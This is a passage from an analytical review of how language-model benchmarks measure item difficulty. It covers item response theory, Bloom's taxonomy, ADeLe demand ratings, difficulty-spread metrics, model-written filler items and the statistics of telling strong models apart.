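The researchers call an item trivial if at least 95% of the models' answers to it are correct. About 69% of the middle-school items and 73% of the high-school items are trivial, calculated from their figures for each topic. The high-school figure leaves out one physical-science topic because its three published rows are identical, probably by mistake. Recall questions are more often trivial (76% in middle school and 83% in high school) than conceptual and applied questions, which are both close to two-thirds. In at least seven combinations of topic and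 question type, more than 90% of items are trivial, including all 31 recall questions on high-school engineering design.

GPT-OSS 120b, the highest scorer, was also one of the three judges that decided which items to keep, so an item whose answer it disputed was likely to be removed before the test. This had a limited effect on its overall scores, which would have fallen from 0.98 to about 0.94 if the researchers had kept all 89 disputed items and the model had failed every one. But its lead over Gemma 4 31b is so small that the selection could easily explain it.

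### The teacher's review

One of the study's authors, who had taught science to grades 7 to 12 for ten years and had no part in generating the items, reviewed 120 from each set. She found that 236 of the 240 (98.3%) matched their standards and that none had a wrong answer. One of the four mismatches was the question about ecosystem services, which asked for a definition, while its standard concerns the relationships between resource management, human populations and biodiversity. Another asked for the unit of frequency under a standard about the amplitude and energy of waves.

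If the sample is representative, the true share of mismatches is probably between 0.7% and 4.2%. That range accounts only for sampling error. A second, independent teacher might count different questions as mismatches, and the study did not measure how often two reviewers would agree.

The review also found gaps in the skills the items tested. None of the 240 items included a diagram or graph or required pupils to interpret data, and many described mathematical relationships in words. The standards call for such work, including planning investigations and building simulations, so a question can match a standard's topic without testing the required skill.

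She found that most of the high-school items do concern high-school topics, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the failed check on school levels. Those topics are no harder for the tested models. She didn't review the labels "recall", "conceptual" and "applied", or assess how hard pupils would find each question.

### High scores as a result for schools

Schroeder and colleagues ask whether their benchmark is too easy. They suspect that the item statistics are poor because the models know the material, rather than because the questions are faulty, and the teacher's review makes this plausible. Near-perfect scores can still be useful to a school that runs a model on its own computers to keep pupils' data private but lacks the equipment for a very large one. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, scored 0.97 on both sets, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at 0.93.

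Used this way, the benchmark is a mastery test, so it does not need to rank the models that pass. The practical difference between passing and failing can be large. Over 1,000 similar questions, Llama 3.1 8b would give at least 200 wrong or incomplete answers, and Nemotron at least 30. A school can reasonably reject Llama on that basis, but it should ignore the one-point gaps between the top three models and choose among them by cost, speed or safety.

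The defence holds for the narrow claim that a model can answer written questions about school science content. A tutor must also read a pupil's graph, work out what the pupil has misunderstood and give useful feedback over several turns of conversation. The researchers list that last skill as one that future benchmarks should measure. A mastery test also needs a pass mark, which they do not propose. The high scores do not justify the division into school levels either, because a model's success on the high-school set adds little information beyond its success on the middle-school set.

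### Levels from recorded results

Results from earlier test takers can replace the author's judgement of difficulty. Ding and colleagues did this for six datasets in Easy2Hard-Bench. For mathematics contests, they used the share of students who solved each problem. For programming and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players, and treated each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. A problem's rating rises when someone fails it, and rises more if that person has a high rating.

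Three existing sets of questions, including the ARC science questions, had no human results, so their difficulties were estimated by applying IRT to the answers of thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The difficulties in every dataset were then scaled to a range from 0 to 1. A contest question about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.13, while one about how many different integers can fit in a 16-by-16 table under certain restrictions has a difficulty of 0.78. A chess puzzle rated 0.5 is not necessarily as hard as a mathematics problem rated 0.5, because different groups of people attempted them.

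The researchers divided each dataset into easy, medium and hard items and tested six leading models of 2024. Accuracy generally fell as the difficulty level rose. This is good evidence that the levels are sound for the contest and programming problems, where they came from people, but weaker evidence for ARC, where they came from other language models. The gaps between the tested models on ARC were also small at every level.

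The levels derived from models were also compared with human judgement. Fifty people said which question in a pair was harder, with five votes on each pair. Many said the ARC pairs were hard to rank, though they had no such trouble with arithmetic word problems. This may be because a science question that depends on one fact is easy for anyone who knows it, which leaves people little else to judge by. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked 2,000 pairs, and its rankings agreed poorly with people's on ARC.

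### Bloom's taxonomy

Cognitive levels often come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. Its revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) defines applying as carrying out a procedure, and analyzing as breaking material into parts and working out how they relate. Science benchmarks have adapted the idea. According to *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), SciKnowEval has five levels, from memory through comprehension, reasoning and discernment to application.

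A question's level does not determine its difficulty. A question about a simple fact can be hard if the fact is obscure, and an analysis question can be easy. Islam and colleagues treated level and difficulty as separate when they built FLAME, so an "apply" question could be easy, medium or hard. They kept only hard questions because the easy and medium ones did not distinguish between the models in early trials.

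Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested the order of the levels directly. They started with professional advice on teaching, diet and caregiving, and a language model wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one piece of it. The test taker has to identify which piece. Each scenario became four multiple-choice questions, one for each of the first four Bloom levels. Eight models answered 2,400 questions per field. The table gives their mean accuracy.

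| Level | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Understand | 56% | 56% | 73% |
| Apply | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| Analyze | 74% | 58% | 81% |

Accuracy does not fall steadily from "remember" to "analyze" in any of the three fields. In teaching, GPT-4o scored 0.88 on "analyze" questions, 0.71 on "remember" and 0.48 on "apply".

The way Chen and colleagues made the levels may explain much of this. All four questions use the same scenario and differ mainly in the wording of the question and the options. A "remember" option only states a piece of advice, while an "analyze" option adds an advantage and a drawback, which may help a model match the advice to the scenario. The researchers also didn't test the questions on people, so nobody knows whether a human would find the "analyze" versions harder. The results are therefore better evidence against these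 labels than against Bloom's taxonomy.

Other studies have found the expected order. *DepthCharge* (2026) describes BloomAPR, a test of repairing faulty programs, in which models succeeded on 81% of "remember" tasks and 43% of "apply" tasks. The "apply" tasks slightly varied the original bugs, so the lower success rate may mean that models had memorised the originals. *DepthCharge* also cites an analysis of 12 benchmarks in which models did worse at higher Bloom levels. When each level comes from different benchmarks, though, subject and format also differ between levels.

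A benchmark maker with thousands of questions may want a language model to assign the levels, but *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) finds few systematic tests of how well that works.

### Rating what each item demands

A single difficulty label combines everything that makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each item on 18 separate scales, a method they call ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three example items for every level.

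ADeLe's separate ratings help to show why an item is hard. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it does not require more advanced arithmetic, so only its length rating would be higher. A separate measure records the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of these items, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Before the discussion, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus.

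To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers use items whose natural-science demand is at least as high as any other demand. They plot the model's accuracy at each level of natural-science demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% accuracy on about 3,800 such items, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the 699 hardest items would lower the average to below 40%, but accuracy at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimated ability.

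This number depends on the rubrics and the person or program that applies them, whereas an IRT estimate depends on which models took the test. If the levels are right, accuracy should fall as demands rise, and for most of the scales it does. Across 15 models, the ratings also predicted which individual items a model would get right. Given one item answered correctly and one answered incorrectly, a predictor based on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for unseen types of task and 75% for new benchmarks. A language model trained on the question text did as well as the predictor on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

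ADeLe is less reliable at the top of its scales. The battery contains few very hard items, and the best of the 15 models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Zhou and colleagues assume that success reaches zero at level 20 and give that assumed point half the total weight in the fit. Estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on an assumption that no test item supports. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem will be greater for current models until someone adds harder items.

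*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the work explains that studies disagree about whether AI can reason because their tests demand very different levels of the same abilities. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts the rubric levels into estimated success rates for the world's population, which would connect ADeLe's ratings to how difficult questions are for people.

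### Predicting human results with language models

Measuring how difficult questions are for people is expensive, because enough people have to sit the test. A language model that could predict their results would be a cheap substitute. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models' difficulty estimates with human results in fields such as medicine and mathematics. Models' high performance often made their estimates less accurate. The models struggled to reproduce students' limitations even when told to act at a particular level of proficiency.

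In one problem from Worden and colleagues' dataset, a recipe needs three-quarters of a cup of chili powder per batch, and pupils must say how many batches they can make with 9 cups. The answer is 12, but a pupil who multiplies 9 by 3 and ignores the rest of the fraction would get 27. To judge how hard the problem is, a model has to anticipate such mistakes and estimate how many pupils will make them.

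Worden and colleagues tested whether four models could tell which of two problems was harder for pupils. The best model was right 68.6% of the time, and accuracy reached 80% for pairs that were far apart in difficulty. All four models did worse than chance at telling which problem better separated strong pupils from weak ones, and the best was right 46.9% of the time.

The June 2026 study of Cambridge reading questions asked 42 models to predict each item's discrimination, using four prompts, which gave 168 combinations of model and prompt. It compared items only with others at the same language level, since a model could otherwise do well just by recognising the level. The median rank correlation between the predicted and human discrimination values was 0.012, and the highest was 0.172.

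Treating the models as test takers worked better. The researchers had the models answer the questions and calculated item-rest correlations from the results, which gave the within-level correlation of 0.231 mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 0.168 to 0.300). This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the items' ranks.

Most of that signal came from differences between models. Three of the four prompts told each model to answer as a test taker of low, medium or high proficiency, but only 8 of the 42 models scored higher at each step. On average, models scored about half a percentage point higher with the "high" prompt than with the "low" one. Prompting one model to act as several students can't replace a varied panel of models, let alone real students.

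The predictions may still help reviewers decide which new questions to review first. If they read the 20% of questions with the lowest predicted discrimination, they would find 41% of those that discriminate poorly among people. About a quarter of the questions they read would discriminate poorly, twice the rate in a random selection.

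## The spread of difficulty within a benchmark

Once researchers have estimated every item's difficulty, they can count a benchmark's items at each level. A plain average weights each difficulty level by its number of items, just as it does each subject. Yifan Sun and colleagues base *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* on the point that every average contains a choice of weights, even if nobody made that choice deliberately.

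Benchmark makers do think about difficulty when they select items. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), they typically look for questions that span a range of difficulty, are clearly answerable and have verifiable answers. These criteria leave the proportions open, and the proportions can decide which of two models comes first. Here is an invented case:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
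| Accuracy on easy items | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on hard items | 30% | 50% |
| Score with 80 easy and 20 hard items | 82% | 78% |
| Score with 50 easy and 50 hard items | 62.5% | 67.5% |

A leads whenever more than two-thirds of the items are easy.

The mix of difficulties can also distort how scores show progress over time. If most items are about equally difficult, models that improve steadily will gain many points as they pass that level of difficulty and few before or after. A 10-point gain early on may therefore reflect a different amount of progress from a 10-point gain later, as *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* warns.

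Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, reweighted real results from 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks, giving more credit for questions that competent models failed. The new ranking mostly agreed with the ranking by accuracy. The Kendall's tau of 0.849 between them implies that about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order. Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook GPT-4o because it answered 5% more of the medium and hard questions. Near the bottom, Qwen2-0.5B, with 20.2% accuracy, overtook DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, after getting 5.5% of the hard questions right against 2.4%. Luck could account for that difference, since blind guessing scores about 10% on ten-option questions, so the swap is a reason for caution about weighting hard questions heavily.

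Weighting questions by something other than difficulty can also change how models rank. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, grouped questions that the same models tended to get right, then varied the weights within and between groups. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. The researchers argue that no distribution of questions is correct for every user.

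The 1PL, the IRT formula that describes each item only by its difficulty, gives the more able model the better chance on every item, so reweighting the items could never make two models swap places. Models A and B do not fit that formula. Sun and colleagues use the 1PL to estimate difficulty, so their warning about rankings depends on real models departing from it. Their inversion counts are one measure of that departure. The higher-ranked model did worse in 24.9% of item-by-item comparisons on GPQA Diamond, and in 4.0% on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest. Chance probably inflates the GPQA Diamond figure, because each model attempted a question only four times. Still, changing the mix of easy and hard questions is more likely to reorder models on GPQA Diamond than on AIME24.

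### Distance from a target and the largest gap

Sun and colleagues place a benchmark's items on a scale from 0 to 1 and take two measurements. The first is the Wasserstein distance, which compares the items with a target spread. It is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match the target. If the target is uniform, meaning equally many items at every level, the distance is

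W = (1/n) Σ |z_i − (i − ½)/n|

where n is the number of items and z_i is the difficulty of the i-th easiest. The second measurement, G, is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties.

Suppose five items have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The uniform target puts them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The items would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so W, the average of these distances, is 0.22. The largest gap, from 0.3 to 1, is 0.7. W does not show whether the items are mostly easy or mostly hard, since a mirror-image set with mostly hard items would also have a W of 0.22.

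Makers of tests for people already look for gaps between item difficulties. *Activity competence among infants and toddlers with developmental disabilities* treats a gap as an opportunity to develop new items. *Item-Level Analysis of a Newly Developed Interactive Nutrition Specific Physical Exam Competency* divides each gap by the combined uncertainty of the two difficulties, because imprecise estimates can create the appearance of a gap where none exists. For AI benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that the uncertainty in W is small, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The standard deviation for G is between 0.017 and 0.041, which is large compared with many of the gaps they report.

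### What the theorems prove

The first theorem shows that one model's lead over another on a benchmark can differ by at most L × W from the lead it would have if the items followed the target spread. W is the distance between the benchmark's spread of difficulty and the target, and L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the difficulty scale. If the lead changes by at most 1 percentage point for every 0.01 of difficulty, L is 1. A benchmark with a distance of 0.12 could then misstate the lead by up to 12 points, so it could not reverse a true lead of more than 12 points.

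The actual distortion may be much smaller than this bound. If one model leads by the same amount at every difficulty, any mix of items gives the right answer. To compute the bound, an auditor needs an estimate of L for the two models as well as the distance.

Another theorem shows when a benchmark can detect training that improves a model only within a certain range of difficulty. If that range is no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between the benchmark's items, it may contain no items, and the scores before and after training would then look the same however often the model repeated the test. If the range is wider, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeated attempts will reveal the improvement.

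The worst case in this theorem is an improvement that stops abruptly at the edges of a gap. This cannot happen under the 1PL, because a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item. If a benchmark's items cover six units of the IRT scale, a gap of 0.165 is about one unit wide. A model in the middle of the gap is half a unit from the nearest item on either side, and each provides 94% of the information that a perfectly matched item would. Gaps of this size matter only if real improvements are much narrower than the 1PL implies.

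### Why uniform is only a default

Both measurements matter only if evenness does, and a third theorem from Sun and colleagues offers a reason to care about it. Suppose that someone knows the average difference between two models across the scale but not where on the scale it lies. Only a uniform target guarantees at least that average difference in the worst case. However, this average already gives every part of the scale equal weight. If researchers stretched the hard end of the scale, a different set of items would count as uniform. Sun and colleagues recommend the uniform target only when nobody has a better one.

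A benchmark's purpose often supplies a better one. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that items of similar difficulty measure ability precisely over a narrow range, while widely spread items measure it less precisely over a wide range. Under the 1PL, 100 items of a single difficulty give a standard error of 0.20 for a model at that level and 0.75 for a model four units above it. If the items are evenly spaced from five units below that level to five units above, the standard errors for the same two models are 0.32 and 0.37. The second design is better for tracking models over many years. A mastery test should have most of its items near the pass mark, so it would have a large W.

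### The survey of 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied their measurements to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine, logic, instruction-following and agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. For the 21 non-agentic benchmarks, 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters attempted every item 4, 8 or 32 times. For the four agentic benchmarks, the researchers used published results from 15 to 66 models. They fitted a 1PL to each benchmark, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions.

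Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more from the uniform target. ScienceQA, a set of 4,241 science questions, had the largest distance, at 0.178. Eight benchmarks had a gap of 0.10 or more. AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, had the largest gap, at 0.217.

Removing any one of the 12 models barely changed the difficulty estimates, whose average correlation with the originals was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The choice of formula is less certain for AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, the sets with the largest gaps. BIC favoured the 1PL over the 2PL on 21 benchmarks, but these three were among the four exceptions. The researchers kept the 1PL for them because the 2PL estimates were unstable.

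### Rescaling within each benchmark

Sun and colleagues calculate the distances and gaps after rescaling each benchmark separately, so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. A benchmark that is too easy throughout can therefore look well spread.

Suppose one set has difficulties evenly spaced from −5 to −3 on the IRT scale, and another has the same number of items evenly spaced from 1 to 3. After rescaling, the two sets are identical, so they have the same distance and largest gap. But a model of ability 3 would have a better than 99.7% chance of answering each item in the first set correctly, and a chance between 50% and 88% for each item in the second. GPQA Diamond's fairly low distance of 0.080 is therefore not evidence that its questions suit today's best models.

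Rescaling also gives one extreme item a lot of influence. If 100 items are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and one more has a difficulty of 5, the 100 items fall in the lowest third of the new scale, with a gap above them. A wrong answer key could make an item look this hard, because hardly any model would give the official answer. An auditor should read the easiest and hardest items before interpreting either measurement, and should publish the original difficulties alongside the rescaled ones.

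### Separating size from design

A small benchmark will have large gaps even if its makers did nothing wrong. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, proves that n points scattered at random over a scale from 0 to 1 have an expected largest gap of

H(n + 1) / (n + 1)

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This gives 0.13 for 30 items and 0.03 for 164. Rescaling fixes two of the items at the ends of the scale, which raises the first figure to 0.14 and hardly changes the second.

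AIME24, with 30 items, has a largest gap of 0.179. By Pinelis's formula, about 11% of random sets of that size would have a gap at least as large, so chance is a reasonable explanation. AIME26, also with 30 items, has a largest gap of 0.119, which is smaller than expected. AMC23 has a largest gap of 0.217, about twice the expected value for 40 items, and fewer than 1% of random sets would have a gap at least as large. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, has a largest gap of 0.165, nearly five times the expected value.

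Six of the eight benchmarks with gaps of 0.10 or more have 50 items or fewer. Sun and colleagues reply that an improvement inside a gap can go unnoticed whatever caused the gap. That is true, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a benchmark has gaps only because it is small, adding ordinary items will shrink them and make its average more precise.

Uniform scatter may also be the wrong comparison for larger sets. Difficulties could instead follow a bell curve, with many items in the middle and few at the ends, which is the starting assumption in the researchers' own 1PL fit. The largest gap then usually lies near one end, where items are sparse. *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers* (2026) proves a similar result for points from an exponential distribution, which thins out in one direction. Even in very large samples, the largest gap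 tends to be only a few places from the most extreme point.

The table compares the five science sets with both patterns. The bell-curve figures are approximate values for a normal distribution after the same rescaling.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Distance for a bell curve | Largest gap | Expected gap, uniform | Expected gap, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
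| MMLU-Pro biology | 717 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.13 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.10 |

Item difficulties in the three MMLU-Pro subjects are about as far from uniform as a bell curve is. Scores in these subjects depend mostly on items in the middle of the difficulty range, which isn't really a defect. ScienceQA's difficulties are further from uniform, so they are either more tightly bunched or skewed toward one end. GPQA Diamond's are closer to uniform than a bell curve is.

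All five largest gaps are bigger than uniform scatter would produce, but no bigger than a bell curve would produce. This weakens one of the study's main checks. Sun and colleagues report that the largest gaps are typically 3.85 times those in uniform random sets of the same size, and 18.8 times for ScienceQA, which they take as evidence of gaps well beyond chance. In the science sets, the gaps could simply come from the sparse tails of a bell curve. HumanEval remains unusual, since a bell curve with 164 items would have a largest gap of about 0.11.

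HumanEval's gap may be partly due to the small number of attempts. Twelve models attempted each item four times, giving 48 results per item. In a 1PL without a guessing floor, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many of those results are correct. The 164 items can therefore have at most 49 different difficulties, apart from slight noise in the calculation. The steps between these difficulties are widest at the ends of the scale, so an item that no model failed can be rated much easier than one with a single failure. More attempts on the existing items would show how much of the gap is real.

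### Evidence from pruning

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether evening out the difficulty improves rankings. They removed items from the crowded parts of the difficulty scale in each of eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with a ranking based on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895, so the gain did not come merely from having fewer items.

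About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlations for three of the eight benchmarks did not improve. With only 12 models, a few changes in rank can noticeably shift a correlation. The result is modest evidence that crowding can distort a ranking, mainly on benchmarks that already disagree with similar ones.

### BenchFill

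Pruning cannot fill a gap. For that, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, a procedure in which a language model rewrites existing items until one has the desired difficulty:

1. Find the largest gap and take its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. Choose the four items closest to the target as "parents", and up to 16 nearby items as examples, with their difficulties.
3. Ask a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, to write four new versions of each parent at the target difficulty.
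4. Have a second model, GPT-5.4, check the answers, and discard any version whose answer it judges wrong.
5. Give the remaining versions to the original panel of models. Estimate each one's difficulty while holding the models' abilities fixed, so that it lands on the benchmark's existing scale.
6. Add these versions to the pool of possible parents and examples, and repeat for up to eight rounds, stopping early if one comes within 0.01 of the target.
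7. Have at least three human experts check the closest version before it joins the benchmark.

One parent problem, from AIME25, asks for the expected number of regions in a disk cut by two perpendicular diameters and 25 random line segments. Its difficulty was 0.750. The new version has one diameter and eight random chords, and its estimated difficulty is 0.674, against a target of 0.671.

The researchers added three items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, with an average of 33%. Placing the items exactly at the midpoints would have reduced it by 35% rather than half, because the next-largest gaps enter the top three once the largest are halved. An equal number of rewrites from randomly chosen parent items reduced it by only 18%, so starting from nearby items and feeding back the measured difficulties helped.

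BenchFill is designed to shorten gaps, so this result shows that it can hit a target difficulty. A better test is whether the new items help detect real improvements. For each of AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26, the researchers gave one model a little extra training aimed at the difficulty of one gap. Average scores on the original 30 problems rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. With one BenchFill item added, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all significant.

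Nearly all of those gains came from the added items. Success on the new item, calculated from the averages, rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. In the last case, Llama-3.1-8B went from failing all 32 attempts to succeeding on all 32, while its average on the other 30 problems hardly changed. This looks more like learning to solve one kind of problem than a general improvement at one level of difficulty. The researchers could test this by adding several unrelated items to the same gap in difficulty and checking whether the model improves on all of them.

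### The risks of model-written items

Wrong answers are the most obvious risk. Of the 24 items that BenchFill first proposed for the eight benchmarks, GPT-5.4 rejected one for an incorrect answer. Human reviewers accepted the other 23 and the replacement for the rejected item. This is encouraging, but a set of 24 items would contain no errors about 5% of the time even if the true error rate were about 12%. The risk is probably greatest for the hardest items, where the checking model is less reliable and human experts need more time.

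Rewritten items can also be too similar to their parents. One parent question is how many white rooks can join six black rooks on an 8-by-8 chessboard if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. The new version has seven black rooks and a 9-by-9 board. Such a pair provides less information than two independent items, and if the parent has leaked into training data, the new version may be compromised too. Because BenchFill picks parents close to a gap, their topics also gain weight in the average, which can unbalance subject coverage.

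The reported average miss of 0.005 from the target difficulty is also somewhat optimistic. BenchFill generates up to 128 versions of an item for each gap and keeps the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. Some of these estimates will be close by luck and would be further off if the models attempted the item again, so fresh attempts on the chosen items would give a fairer figure. The difficulties are also estimated from 12 particular models, and a new item that fills a gap for them may not fill it for stronger ones.

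These concerns grow with the number of added items. Sun and colleagues have released enlarged versions of four contest sets, expanding AMC23 from 40 items to 80 and the three AIME sets from 30 each to between 50 and 53. Models wrote between 40% and 50% of the items in these versions, so scores on them are not comparable with scores on the original contests. Developers who use them can report scores on the original and added items separately. If a model improves only on the added items, someone should check whether it has learned patterns in the rewriting model's output.

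## Telling strong models apart

Gaps in difficulty matter most at the top of the scale, where people compare new models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Separability is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than chance would produce. It falls when a benchmark is saturated, has too few items, or has items so hard that every model fails nearly all of them.

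EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings from 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,202. The leaderboard separates Fable from Sonnet, since their intervals do not overlap. Sonnet and Opus are only two points apart, which is too close to rank them given that the uncertainty in Sonnet's rating is many times larger.

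Some tests built for the strongest models are now saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Developers also cite achievements outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions two solved problems in black hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced in 30 hours. These achievements are impressive, but they can't be used to rank two models unless both are given the same problem.

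### How large a lead has to be

The number of items limits how small a lead a benchmark can detect. If two models both have accuracy p and their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores on n items has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A lead has to be about twice that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The table gives the required lead in percentage points.

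| Benchmark | Items | Both near 50% | Both near 90% | Both near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 all scored near 90% on GPQA Diamond, within two points of each other, their order would mean very little. A two-point lead on MMLU-Pro would be well outside sampling error, but it could still come from different subject strengths or faulty questions.

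These figures are somewhat too strict, because strong models tend to fail the same items. A paired comparison allows for this by counting only the items on which the two models differ. Suppose model A fails 8 of GPQA Diamond's items and model B fails 12, including 4 that A also fails. A leads by 96.0% to 93.9%. They differ on 12 items, of which A gets 8 right and B gets 4. Two equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time, so the lead is little evidence that A is better.

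By the same reasoning, if a model fails five or fewer items on a benchmark, no later model can be shown to be better on it, even a perfect one. The later model would need to win at least six items, even if it lost none, because equally able models would split five items 5–0 about 6% of the time and six items 6–0 about 3% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a model reaches this point at 97.5%. FrontierMath Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and on a set of that size a score of 98% means a single failure. Wrong answer keys further lower the score above which models can't be told apart.

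### An audit of 11 benchmarks

A large benchmark can also consist mostly of questions that every strong model answers correctly. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem in 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions. They tested eight models that were strong in 2024, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four weaker ones from 2023 and 2024, such as Vicuna-7B. They added the weaker models because the strong ones alone would have answered most questions correctly, leaving little variation to analyse.

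Their neural estimator was one of the four tools in the simulation study described earlier. It fits the 4PL, the formula with both a guessing floor and a ceiling, and correctly predicted 80% of held-out results. Four conventional ways of fitting the same formula predicted 71% to 72% correctly. The table gives the average item values for each benchmark, from hardest to easiest.

| Benchmark | Items | Difficulty | Discrimination | Ceiling | Fisher information |
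|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 800 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 3,000 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.0006 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| MATH | 5,000 | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| MBPP | 500 | −0.35 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.0007 |
| BBH | 6,511 | −0.60 | 1.38 | 0.87 | 0.0006 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −0.64 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 0.0005 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
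| MMLU | 14,042 | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.0008 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.0006 |
| ARC Challenge | 295 | −1.16 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |

Question difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even the hardest questions were far too easy for the leading models of the time.

That conclusion is fair for ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K, where strong models answered nearly every question correctly. It is odd for TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, because strong models failed about half of them. In the 4PL, such failures can be explained by either great difficulty or a low ceiling, and the fit here relied heavily on low ceilings.

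Later results show that this was at least partly a mistake. GPQA Diamond's items had an average ceiling of 0.64, yet OpenAI's o3 scored above 80% on the benchmark in 2025. Many of the items that looked flawed or unanswerable were simply too hard for the 2024 panel. They were harder than the audit could measure, so the gap between item difficulty and model ability was smaller than the audit reported.

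The underlying problem is that each item's four values depend on only 12 right-or-wrong results. Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by refitting the statistical model to random samples of 30%, 50% and 70% of the items. The new values' correlations with the originals ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 AI models, so the test doesn't measure how much the values would change with different models.

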